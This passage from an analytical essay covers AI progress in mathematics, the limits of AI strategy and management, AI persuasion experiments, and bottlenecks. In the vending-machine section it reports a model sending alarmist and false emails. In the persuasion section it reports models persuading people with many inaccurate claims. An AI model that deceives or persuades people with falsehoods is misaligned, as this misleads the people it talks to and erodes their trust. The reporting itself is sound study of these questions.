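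Part of the rise came from correcting the test. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, and Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's score went from about 35% to 72.5% with no change to the model. Errors in an answer key lower the highest score a model can get, as they did in Land and Bikel's data. If the old key marked about half of all correct answers wrong, the best score in July 2025 should have been nearer 10% than 5%, so the correction doesn't account for most of the rise.

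OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to explain the scores, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern. A model that solves nearly every problem must also have solved nearly all of the withheld ones.

### Sixty-eight open problems

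The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were open in August 2026. For a new test, FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. He chose only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof language Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

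Allowing disproofs raises the maximum possible score. An earlier Epoch AI collection asks for objects that may not exist, such as a graph with a certain property, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution. In the Erdős set, where a disproof also counts, only a conjecture that is independent of Lean's axioms is impossible to settle.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four settled none. The testers had metered Astra at an older model's prices, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, so a tight budget didn't cause the failures.

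So the same model nearly completed Tier 4 and failed on 97% of the Erdős set. The S-shaped success curve from item response theory shows how this can happen. With a slope of 1, going from 5% to 97.6% takes about 6.6 units of ability. A model that scores 97.6% on one set and 3% on another faces a difference in difficulty of about 7.2 units. These two numbers are enough to work out what the curve implies for earlier and later models:

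| Ability gained since July 2025 | Tier 4 | Erdős set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 5% | 0.004% |
| 2 units | 28% | 0.03% |
| 4 units | 74% | 0.2% |
| 6.6 units (GPT-6 Astra) | 97.6% | 3% |
| 8.6 units | 99.7% | 18% |
| 10.6 units | over 99.9% | 62% |

While the Tier 4 score climbs from 5% to 74%, the expected number of solved Erdős problems stays well below one. Someone who tracked only the Erdős problems would keep seeing no solved problems and might conclude that the models had stopped improving. Tier 4 scores alone would show enormous progress followed by almost none.

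The table treats all the problems in a set as equally hard, and they aren't. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and solved three more problems:

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all selections from n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n | false | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
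| 74 | A network that is very nearly two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours | false | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers involve many more than log n different primes | true | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | The Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees | true | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent of some network-avoidance problem | true | 1 of 3 | $617 |
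| 56 others | | unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

If every attempt on every problem had the same 3% chance of success, six successes in a row on problem 74 would be practically impossible. Difficulty must therefore vary widely within the set, so as ability rises, the problems should be solved more gradually than the single curve suggests. The 172 failures imply an average chance of success of less than about 1.7% per attempt on the other 56 problems. But if Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all three attempts about 30% of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of the 56.

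The scores may also understate mathematical ability, because the model has to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof whose full Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems in the harder set had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from an OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). On the curve, going from 3% to 25% solved takes about 2.4 units of ability. However, OpenAI was not limited to $300 per problem, so higher spending could explain part of the gain.

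### Four famous problems

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives about 6n pairs, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away. Erdős used similar scalings to get a number of pairs that outgrows every fixed multiple of n, but conjectured that no arrangements could keep reaching n^(1+δ) pairs as n grows, for any fixed δ above zero.

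OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs of points at distance one, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. This δ is small, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10^21, but any positive δ refutes the conjecture. The model replaced the grid with more complicated number systems that contain far more steps of length one.

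Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex. They trace the argument's crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof that assumes only two older results. OpenAI's announcement didn't include a cost.

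The Cycle Double Cover conjecture, from the 1970s, is that every finite network has a collection of loops that together run along every link exactly twice, unless the network contains a link whose removal would cut part of it off. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces together run along every edge exactly twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture. *Beyond the Library* describes a 5,713-line Lean version of the proof, which again relies on some earlier results.

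OpenAI's staff chose the problem and wrote the prompt. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, they told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The proof combined methods that people had already tried and extended them slightly.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be undone near every point, and in 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that the whole rule can then be undone. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample that he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. Roytburg (2026), in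 *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone.

This was the easiest of the four results to verify, because anyone can calculate the determinant and plug in the three points. A Lean check was available by the next morning. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to Alpöge. It is unclear how much Alpöge steered the search or what the search cost. The counterexample is in three dimensions, so the two-dimensional case remains open.

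One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they can, because in some cases the equations make a fluid's speed infinite within a finite time. Genewein and colleagues specify that the proof is for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, so it doesn't by itself show that solutions can break down without one. OpenAI says it has certified the proof in Lean.

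Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the solution cost millions of dollars and used roughly 10,000 agents. The human contribution is in dispute. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* attributes the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on the related Euler equations, alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies using their work, but told reporters it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

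### Counting the failures

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that in most of the evidence on AI and mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". A system that could solve only 1% of the 652 open Erdős problems would still give its developer six or seven successes to announce. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while trying its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but didn't say how large the collection was.

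Some announced solutions were not new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had only found existing solutions.

Unreported failures also make solutions look cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find these results would cost "roughly $2,000" in total. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead read the figure as an upper limit for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it spent money on without success.

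The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems in the Erdős set that Epoch AI solved cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 140 times as much. A company that reported only the successes could truthfully say it solved five important open problems for about $320 each, even though the cost of all attempts came to about $44,000 per problem solved.

### Problems that only seemed hard

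Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks a problem can stay unsolved because it has a reputation for being hard. Experts and students spend less time on it, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for decades. He told Scientific American that he expects language models to keep finding such solutions.

Some of the open problems that AI has solved may have been easier than their history suggests. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and yielded to small changes to well-known techniques. The proofs of the Cycle Double Cover and Erdős–Sós conjectures are short. Most experts believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. Persistence may also explain part of the models' success, since few mathematicians would spend months on a problem that everyone else had failed to solve, while a user can prompt 64 agents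 to keep going.

An experiment with an older model gives similar evidence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds without internet access and passed on what they had learned. Their 22-page draft arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew that the problem had a solution, so the run was much more likely to succeed than an attempt at a typical open problem. Still, the result suggests that some famous problems were within reach of existing models before anyone organised enough effort to solve them.

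But calling a problem "easy" explains little if people do so only after seeing the solution. Mathematicians worked on the Erdős–Sós conjecture for over 60 years, and a textbook-length effort on special cases didn't lead them to the short proof. A short proof can be very hard to find because the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. If AI systems can find short proofs that generations of experts missed, that is a real advantage, and nobody knows how many such proofs exist.

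The explanation also fits some cases better than others. Bloom considers the unit distance conjecture and two other Erdős problems solved by AI, numbers 146 and 183, famous in their fields, and many papers and partial results had preceded their solutions. He thinks Astra's proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of its five, and expects people will need some time to understand it properly.

The rival reading is that models are becoming able to solve harder problems and haven't yet reached a limit. Most results so far fit both this reading and Sutherland's, because models with rising ability would also solve the easiest remaining problems first. The two readings lead to different predictions. If models are mainly solving problems that were easier than their reputations suggested, those problems will run out and progress will stall. If their ability is rising, they will go on to solve problems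 that earlier models seriously attempted and failed to solve.

The Erdős set provides some early evidence on this. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, while the four other models failed on both. That is a large difference, although Astra may simply be better at writing Lean. The October count is stronger evidence. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra account for five of the 17 solved problems, and the other 12 were solved by others. Astra had already failed at least twice on all but seven of the problems it didn't solve, so others solved at least five problems that it had repeatedly failed to solve.

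### What a list fixed in advance can show

A list of problems fixed in advance supplies the missing denominator. Bloom picked the 68 problems in August, before OpenAI chose which of its October results to publish, so that choice couldn't affect the list. The 25% is therefore a lower bound on the share of those problems that people and AI systems could solve by then, even if nobody reported failures. It isn't a success rate for any particular model, because measuring that would require the same budget and number of attempts for every problem.

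Another fixed list, First Proof, uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so every problem is solvable. In the first batch, in early 2026, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. In the second batch, which used models available in late May, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade from expert referees on seven of ten problems. Tao puts the cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The batches contained different problems, so the rise from two to seven is only a rough measure of progress. The results do suggest that models can already do plenty of real research that falls between Tier 4 and the Erdős set in difficulty.

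Small differences in success rates on such lists mean little. Two successes out of 68 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, so one new idea could conceivably solve several of them. Published solutions may also appear in future models' training data, so testers will have to leave out problems solved before each model's data ends.

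The remaining problems will be harder on average than those already solved, so a falling success rate wouldn't be evidence of a barrier. If several generations of models improved clearly on other tests and received larger budgets, but solved none of the remaining 51 problems, that would be stronger evidence. Even then, the problems could still be many units of ability away, as the Erdős set was in July 2025. The fact that no barrier has appeared so far is also only modest evidence that none exists, because a barrier far above current models' ability wouldn't affect their scores.

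If newer models keep solving more of the list at $300 per problem, ability is rising. If the share grows only when developers spend more, the gains come mostly from added computing, and the logarithmic returns seen in chess may be a better guide to future progress. Adamczewski and Bloom propose measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget and with the number of attempts, which would help distinguish the effect of ability from that of computing.

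## How much does superior intelligence help in persuading people and in long-term strategy?

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps much less with strategy than with tasks whose results can be checked sooner. A company may need ten years to find out whether its strategy worked, while a mathematician can check a finished proof within months. Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery, but to have little or no advantage in leading companies and countries.

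### The case against superhuman strategists

The argument has four steps:

1. Some goals are short-term, which means that they lead to something others can judge on its own merits, such as a computer program, a bridge design or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out.
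2. The further ahead anyone tries to predict a society, the more uncertain the outcome becomes. Sophisticated methods beat rules of thumb by a wide margin at short range, but the margin shrinks until a rule of thumb does just as well.
3. Strategists rely on such predictions, so extra reasoning adds little to a long-term strategy.
4. People will have AI tools for short-term tasks. An AI system with long-term goals would have to outdo people who use those tools, and its main remaining advantage would be in strategy, where extra reasoning adds little.

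Barak and Edelman compare predicting a society to predicting the weather. They claim that small changes in a society can have large effects, but not that societies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system.

They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system gets no reward until the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. Only one attempt in 23,000 then gets through 1,000 steps. A company also can't replay last year to try a different decision, as AlphaZero could replay a chess position to try a different move. This is a serious obstacle for a system that learns only from final results, but a system running a company would have more to learn from, such as weekly sales figures.

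The essay compares two imaginary companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to win customers, and the chief executive can check whether market share rises. The other has an AI chief executive with a long-term plan that nobody can check piece by piece. Its reasons might resemble a chess program's reasons for giving up its queen, which can consist of an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The owners would have to follow the plan blindly for years to benefit from it.

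Barak and Edelman doubt that a board of directors would agree to this. They also doubt that such elaborate plans would work, because the real world is much less predictable than chess. They can't rule out an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition for good decisions, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for one in AI's achievements.

### Swedish test scores

Their evidence about people comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish army entrance test results. The average man scores 5 on the army's scale, and the standard deviation is two points.

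| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
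| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large company scores higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of Swedish men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%, yet the company head earns three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick and accurate processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They think it unlikely that companies are all making a mistake by not hiring cleverer leaders, since the pay is high enough to attract them.

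The table also contains some evidence against them. Chief executives of larger companies score higher, as we would expect if ability helps people lead. This isn't conclusive either, because larger companies may simply have more applicants with impressive degrees. The doctors' high average partly reflects how medical schools choose their students, so it doesn't show how much a doctor's daily work depends on the ability the army measured.

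A bigger problem is that companies also want experience, stamina, contacts and skill with people, and the candidate with the best combination is rarely the cleverest. If the cognitive score had a correlation of only 0.25 with overall suitability for the job, and companies hired the most suitable person in every thousand, the people they hired would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in suitability. On the cognitive test, they would be only 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above average, which matches the Swedish figure for large companies.

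But a correlation of 0.5 would give almost the same figure if companies were less selective and hired from the most suitable tenth of the population. So we can't tell from the average score alone whether ability matters a little or a lot.

Even a weak relation could matter for a system far outside the human range. If each standard deviation of ability adds 0.25 standard deviations of suitability, a system ten standard deviations above average in ability would gain 2.5 standard deviations of suitability, enough to put an otherwise average candidate in the top 1%. This assumes that the benefit of ability keeps growing at the same rate beyond the human range. We can't test this with the Swedish data, which cover only humans.

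An AI chief executive would also differ from a human one in experience. Barak and Edelman estimate that an office worker takes in about two million tokens of text a year, while developers train AI systems on a trillion or so. That is about 500,000 years of reading (the essay's figure of five million seems to be a slip). The AI would therefore know of far more companies than any person does, but mostly from reading about them, while a human chief executive has usually spent decades working in a few.

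### Strategy without long-range prediction

The third step is the weakest, because a strategist can change course as events unfold, just as a machine could keep correcting a pinball's path. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one makes slightly better decisions that let it grow 1% more each quarter. After ten years it is 49% larger than the other, although nobody in either company has predicted anything more than three months ahead.

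Competitors would copy some of those decisions, so the real lead would probably be smaller. Still, an advantage in short-term tasks can become a long-term one in this way. The usual reply is that a human chief executive with AI advisers could make the same good decisions. The disagreement is then about whether the human adds anything to what the advisers can do alone.

The history of chess suggests that people may eventually add nothing to the AI systems they work with. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman themselves note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. Unlike a chess game, a company needs someone to decide its purpose, and its owners may want a person to do that. But a person can decide the company's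 purpose without making its daily decisions.

One reader of the essay objected that scientists pursue long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later completed the proof, and other mathematicians could check each partial result. Many long-term projects can be divided into steps that people can check, and an AI system that excels at such steps would be useful for a large share of them. The essay's argument works best for plans that offer no reliable sign of success until the end.

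Another reader pointed out that an AI system needs only one brilliant strategy that people can't match, so generally diminishing returns don't rule out a decisive advantage. That is true, but the system would also have to recognise the strategy in advance, and step 2 is a reason to think this is difficult.

### AI systems as managers

Researchers have started testing AI systems as managers of very small businesses. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It orders products from suppliers and tells a separate agent when to restock.

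Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, so its attempts to restock failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails about an imminent business failure and then declared the business closed. In another email it complained about unauthorised fees after the closure.

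In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some items below cost and let employees talk it into discounts.

Someone with ordinary common sense would have checked whether the delivery had come and noticed that the prices were too low, so neither failure had much to do with the limits of prediction. These results therefore don't support the claim that intelligence is of little use to a manager. However, they weaken the reply that a strategist can adapt, at least for those models, because a manager who doesn't notice a mistake can't correct it.

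A more recent test, *AutoVend* (2026), puts an AI agent in charge of a network of vending machines. Customers can't buy stock from the shared warehouse until it is on a machine's shelves, so the agent has to weigh the cost of each restocking trip against the sales it loses when shelves are empty. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock.

Most of the agents did worse than the rules, so they were below the skill ceiling, even though the result looks like the second step of the argument, in which a rule of thumb does as well as a sophisticated method. A capable agent could also write such rules into a program, follow them and spend its effort on whatever they don't cover. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to measure whether AI managers' lead over people who use AI tools shrinks as the period gets longer.

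The best-known result in negotiation is from 2022, when Cicero, an AI system built by Meta, played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. In this board game, players negotiate alliances and can betray each other. Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The games had fixed rules and ended within hours, so winning one is a short-term goal by the essay's definition, but Cicero's success shows that an AI system can do well at a task that depends on getting people to cooperate.

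### What makes a language model persuasive

Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much in manipulating people. They remark that being smarter is little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Adults may be different, since they can follow an argument and change their minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

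The models moved opinions by about nine points in an average condition. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
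| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a simple instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 |

Model size had a logarithmic effect on persuasiveness, as computing power does on chess strength. Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.6 points. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing. The 1.6-point figure is uncertain for the strongest models, because the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness among models that commercial developers had trained further in their own ways.

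Further training after the main run made more difference than added computing power. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. Letting a second model pick the replies raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The most persuasive models packed their messages with claims that a reader could check. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the reader's moral values worked less well. But many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make up information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

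Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with skilled people, in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI systems ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The conversations were written, and nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

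The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised with real listeners and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the first experiment with these debaters, the AI systems still moved opinions by 6.0 points more than they did. The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have written at important moments. After coaching, they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI.

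Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI systems down and shortened their messages to match the debaters, the systems' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the level of the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

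The AI systems weren't much better than the coached debaters at choosing what to say in 50 words. They won because they could say far more in the same time. That is still an advantage in practice, because users don't have to slow the systems down. But the result suggests that making the systems more intelligent may improve their persuasiveness less than their lead over people implies.

The 2026 systems moved opinions by 13.9 points on average in the experiments with debaters. The newer GPT-4o had already reached 11.8 points in the 2025 study, even though it wasn't always given the most effective instructions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and control groups, and the later one included some old systems. But persuasiveness doesn't seem to have risen nearly as fast as scores on difficult mathematics over the same period.

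### Beating people and moving people

An AI system can be much more persuasive than the best people and still change minds only a little. The table gives the effects of AI and of the best people in the 2026 experiments, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The last two rows cover the same conversations, for 2,782 people who answered a follow-up survey.

| Measure | Human persuaders | AI | AI's lead |
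|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, against canvassers | 6.9 points | 12.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Donation from a £1 bonus, against canvassers | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence | 14.7 pence |
| Attitudes in the follow-up group, immediately | 7.3 points | 12.9 points | 5.6 points |
| The same group, 5 to 10 months later | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

In the donation experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is much better established. About 4.5 months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable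 effect on donations.

The effects on attitudes also faded. After a median of ten months, the AI kept about 14% of its original effect, compared with 5% for people. The AI's effect was then nearly five times as large as the human effect, the highest ratio in the table, but the difference was only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The ratio also means little when the human effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

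In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. A single conversation can evidently have an effect that lasts for months, but after most of a year the effect is small. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports similar immediate effects from other experiments in four countries, where chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by ten percentage points or more. But a campaign also has to get people to talk to the chatbot. If 2% of an electorate have a conversation that moves them by 13.9 points, the average shift across the whole electorate is 0.28 points. If only 1.9 of the 13.9 points remain by election day, the average shift is 0.04 points.

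The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that commentators exaggerated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. One reason it gives is that people are hard to reach. It also argues that voters' circumstances and culture matter more than anything AI produces. The most persuasive systems didn't exist then, but a more persuasive chatbot doesn't make anyone more willing to spend 15 minutes discussing politics with it.

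AI makes large numbers of conversations affordable. The experimenters paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once for much less each. A campaign that can't afford to send a canvasser to every voter might therefore gain more from the lower price than from the extra six points.

### The prediction about persuasion

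In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". They make the same prediction about geopolitical forecasting, for the same reason.

The 2026 experiments don't test this prediction directly. Changing a survey answer does people no harm, and many people give to charity without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, for this reason. A direct test would have to persuade people to do something that is bad for them, and few ethics committees would approve one that did serious harm. Researchers could still try to persuade people to make a slightly worse choice, such as taking the worse of two phone contracts.

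Under the prediction, the trained people can also use simple automated tools. In the experiments they couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-generated text out of their messages but also slowed them down. A canvasser with a library of prepared answers could send many more facts per minute. Because speed explains much of the AI's lead, such a library might remove a good part of that lead.

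The reasoning behind the prediction has fared worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people, but write that "speed limitations are irrelevant in most areas". Speed mattered a great deal in written persuasion. The results also show that estimating a skill ceiling from people alone can be misleading. The debaters were all about equally persuasive, probably because they shared the same limit on how fast a person can write, rather than because they were close to the best possible result. A system without that limit did better than any of them.

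It is unclear how far this advantage extends beyond written conversations between strangers. People may do better face to face, or with listeners who already trust them. A chief executive, for example, has to persuade the same staff and investors for years, and they eventually find out which of her claims were true. Listeners in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. An AI system that relied on making many partly false claims might persuade listeners in a single conversation but lose their trust over a year.

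## How do gains on tasks turn into gains in the world?

A consultant spends 80 hours researching and writing a report and 20 hours meeting with the client. If an AI system does the research and writing 100 times faster, they take 0.8 hours, but the meetings still take 20. The whole job then takes 20.8 hours instead of 100, which is 4.8 times faster. Even an AI system that did the research and writing instantly would make the job only five times faster.

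Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they become. The meetings are a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole result however much the other steps improve. Making the AI system another 100 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to just under 5.

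A small advantage can also grow. Suppose one of two players has a 51% chance of winning each round of a game. Her chance of being ahead is about 54% after 100 rounds, 73% after 1,000, and 98% after 10,000. Luck matters less over many rounds, as it did for the skilled poker player.

### When an advantage shrinks and when it grows

The bottleneck calculation applies when a job has steps that nobody can skip or speed up. The compounding calculation applies only when there are many independent rounds. A fund that makes 10,000 unrelated bets can profit reliably from a small forecasting advantage, but not if all the bets depend on the same guess about interest rates, because they then count as one round.

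The player also has to survive her losses. If she starts with ten coins and wins or loses one each round, she has a 67% chance of eventually going broke, despite her advantage. With 100 coins, the risk falls to about 2%.

In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a small advantage can bring a large gain even without many rounds. If every customer buys the best translation program, a program that is 1% better can take the whole market, although its users gain only 1%. The developer's gain is then a poor measure of the world's gain. Winning can also make the next win more likely. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that if intelligence depended mostly on computing power, the smartest AI system could earn huge profits, buy more chips and become smarter still, but he doubts that intelligence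 depends mostly on computing power.

In a conflict, bottlenecks that slow both sides equally don't change their relative strength, and an attacker can even benefit from bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that "weak links", the steps that hold back a whole process, delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can do great damage. Suppose a bank is safe only if all 20 of its defences hold, and each has a 99% chance of holding. The bank is then safe 82% of the time. If an AI system helps attackers cut one of those chances to 50%, the bank is safe only 41% of the time, and perfecting the other 19 defences would raise that only to 50%.

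But the compounding calculation fits some conflicts better than others. A hacker whose attempt fails can usually try again, while a country that loses a major war may not be able to fight another, so a 51% chance of winning is little reason to go to war.

### What a task needs besides intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return to labour or capital is how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, because planes are the bottleneck. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

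He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then lists five things that could hold it back. The last column of the table gives ways around them, most of which he suggests.

| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Experiments on cell cultures that replace those on live animals |
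| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without new measurements | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting each other move chaotically | Better measuring tools, which help much less when the system is chaotic |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Improving how trials work |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

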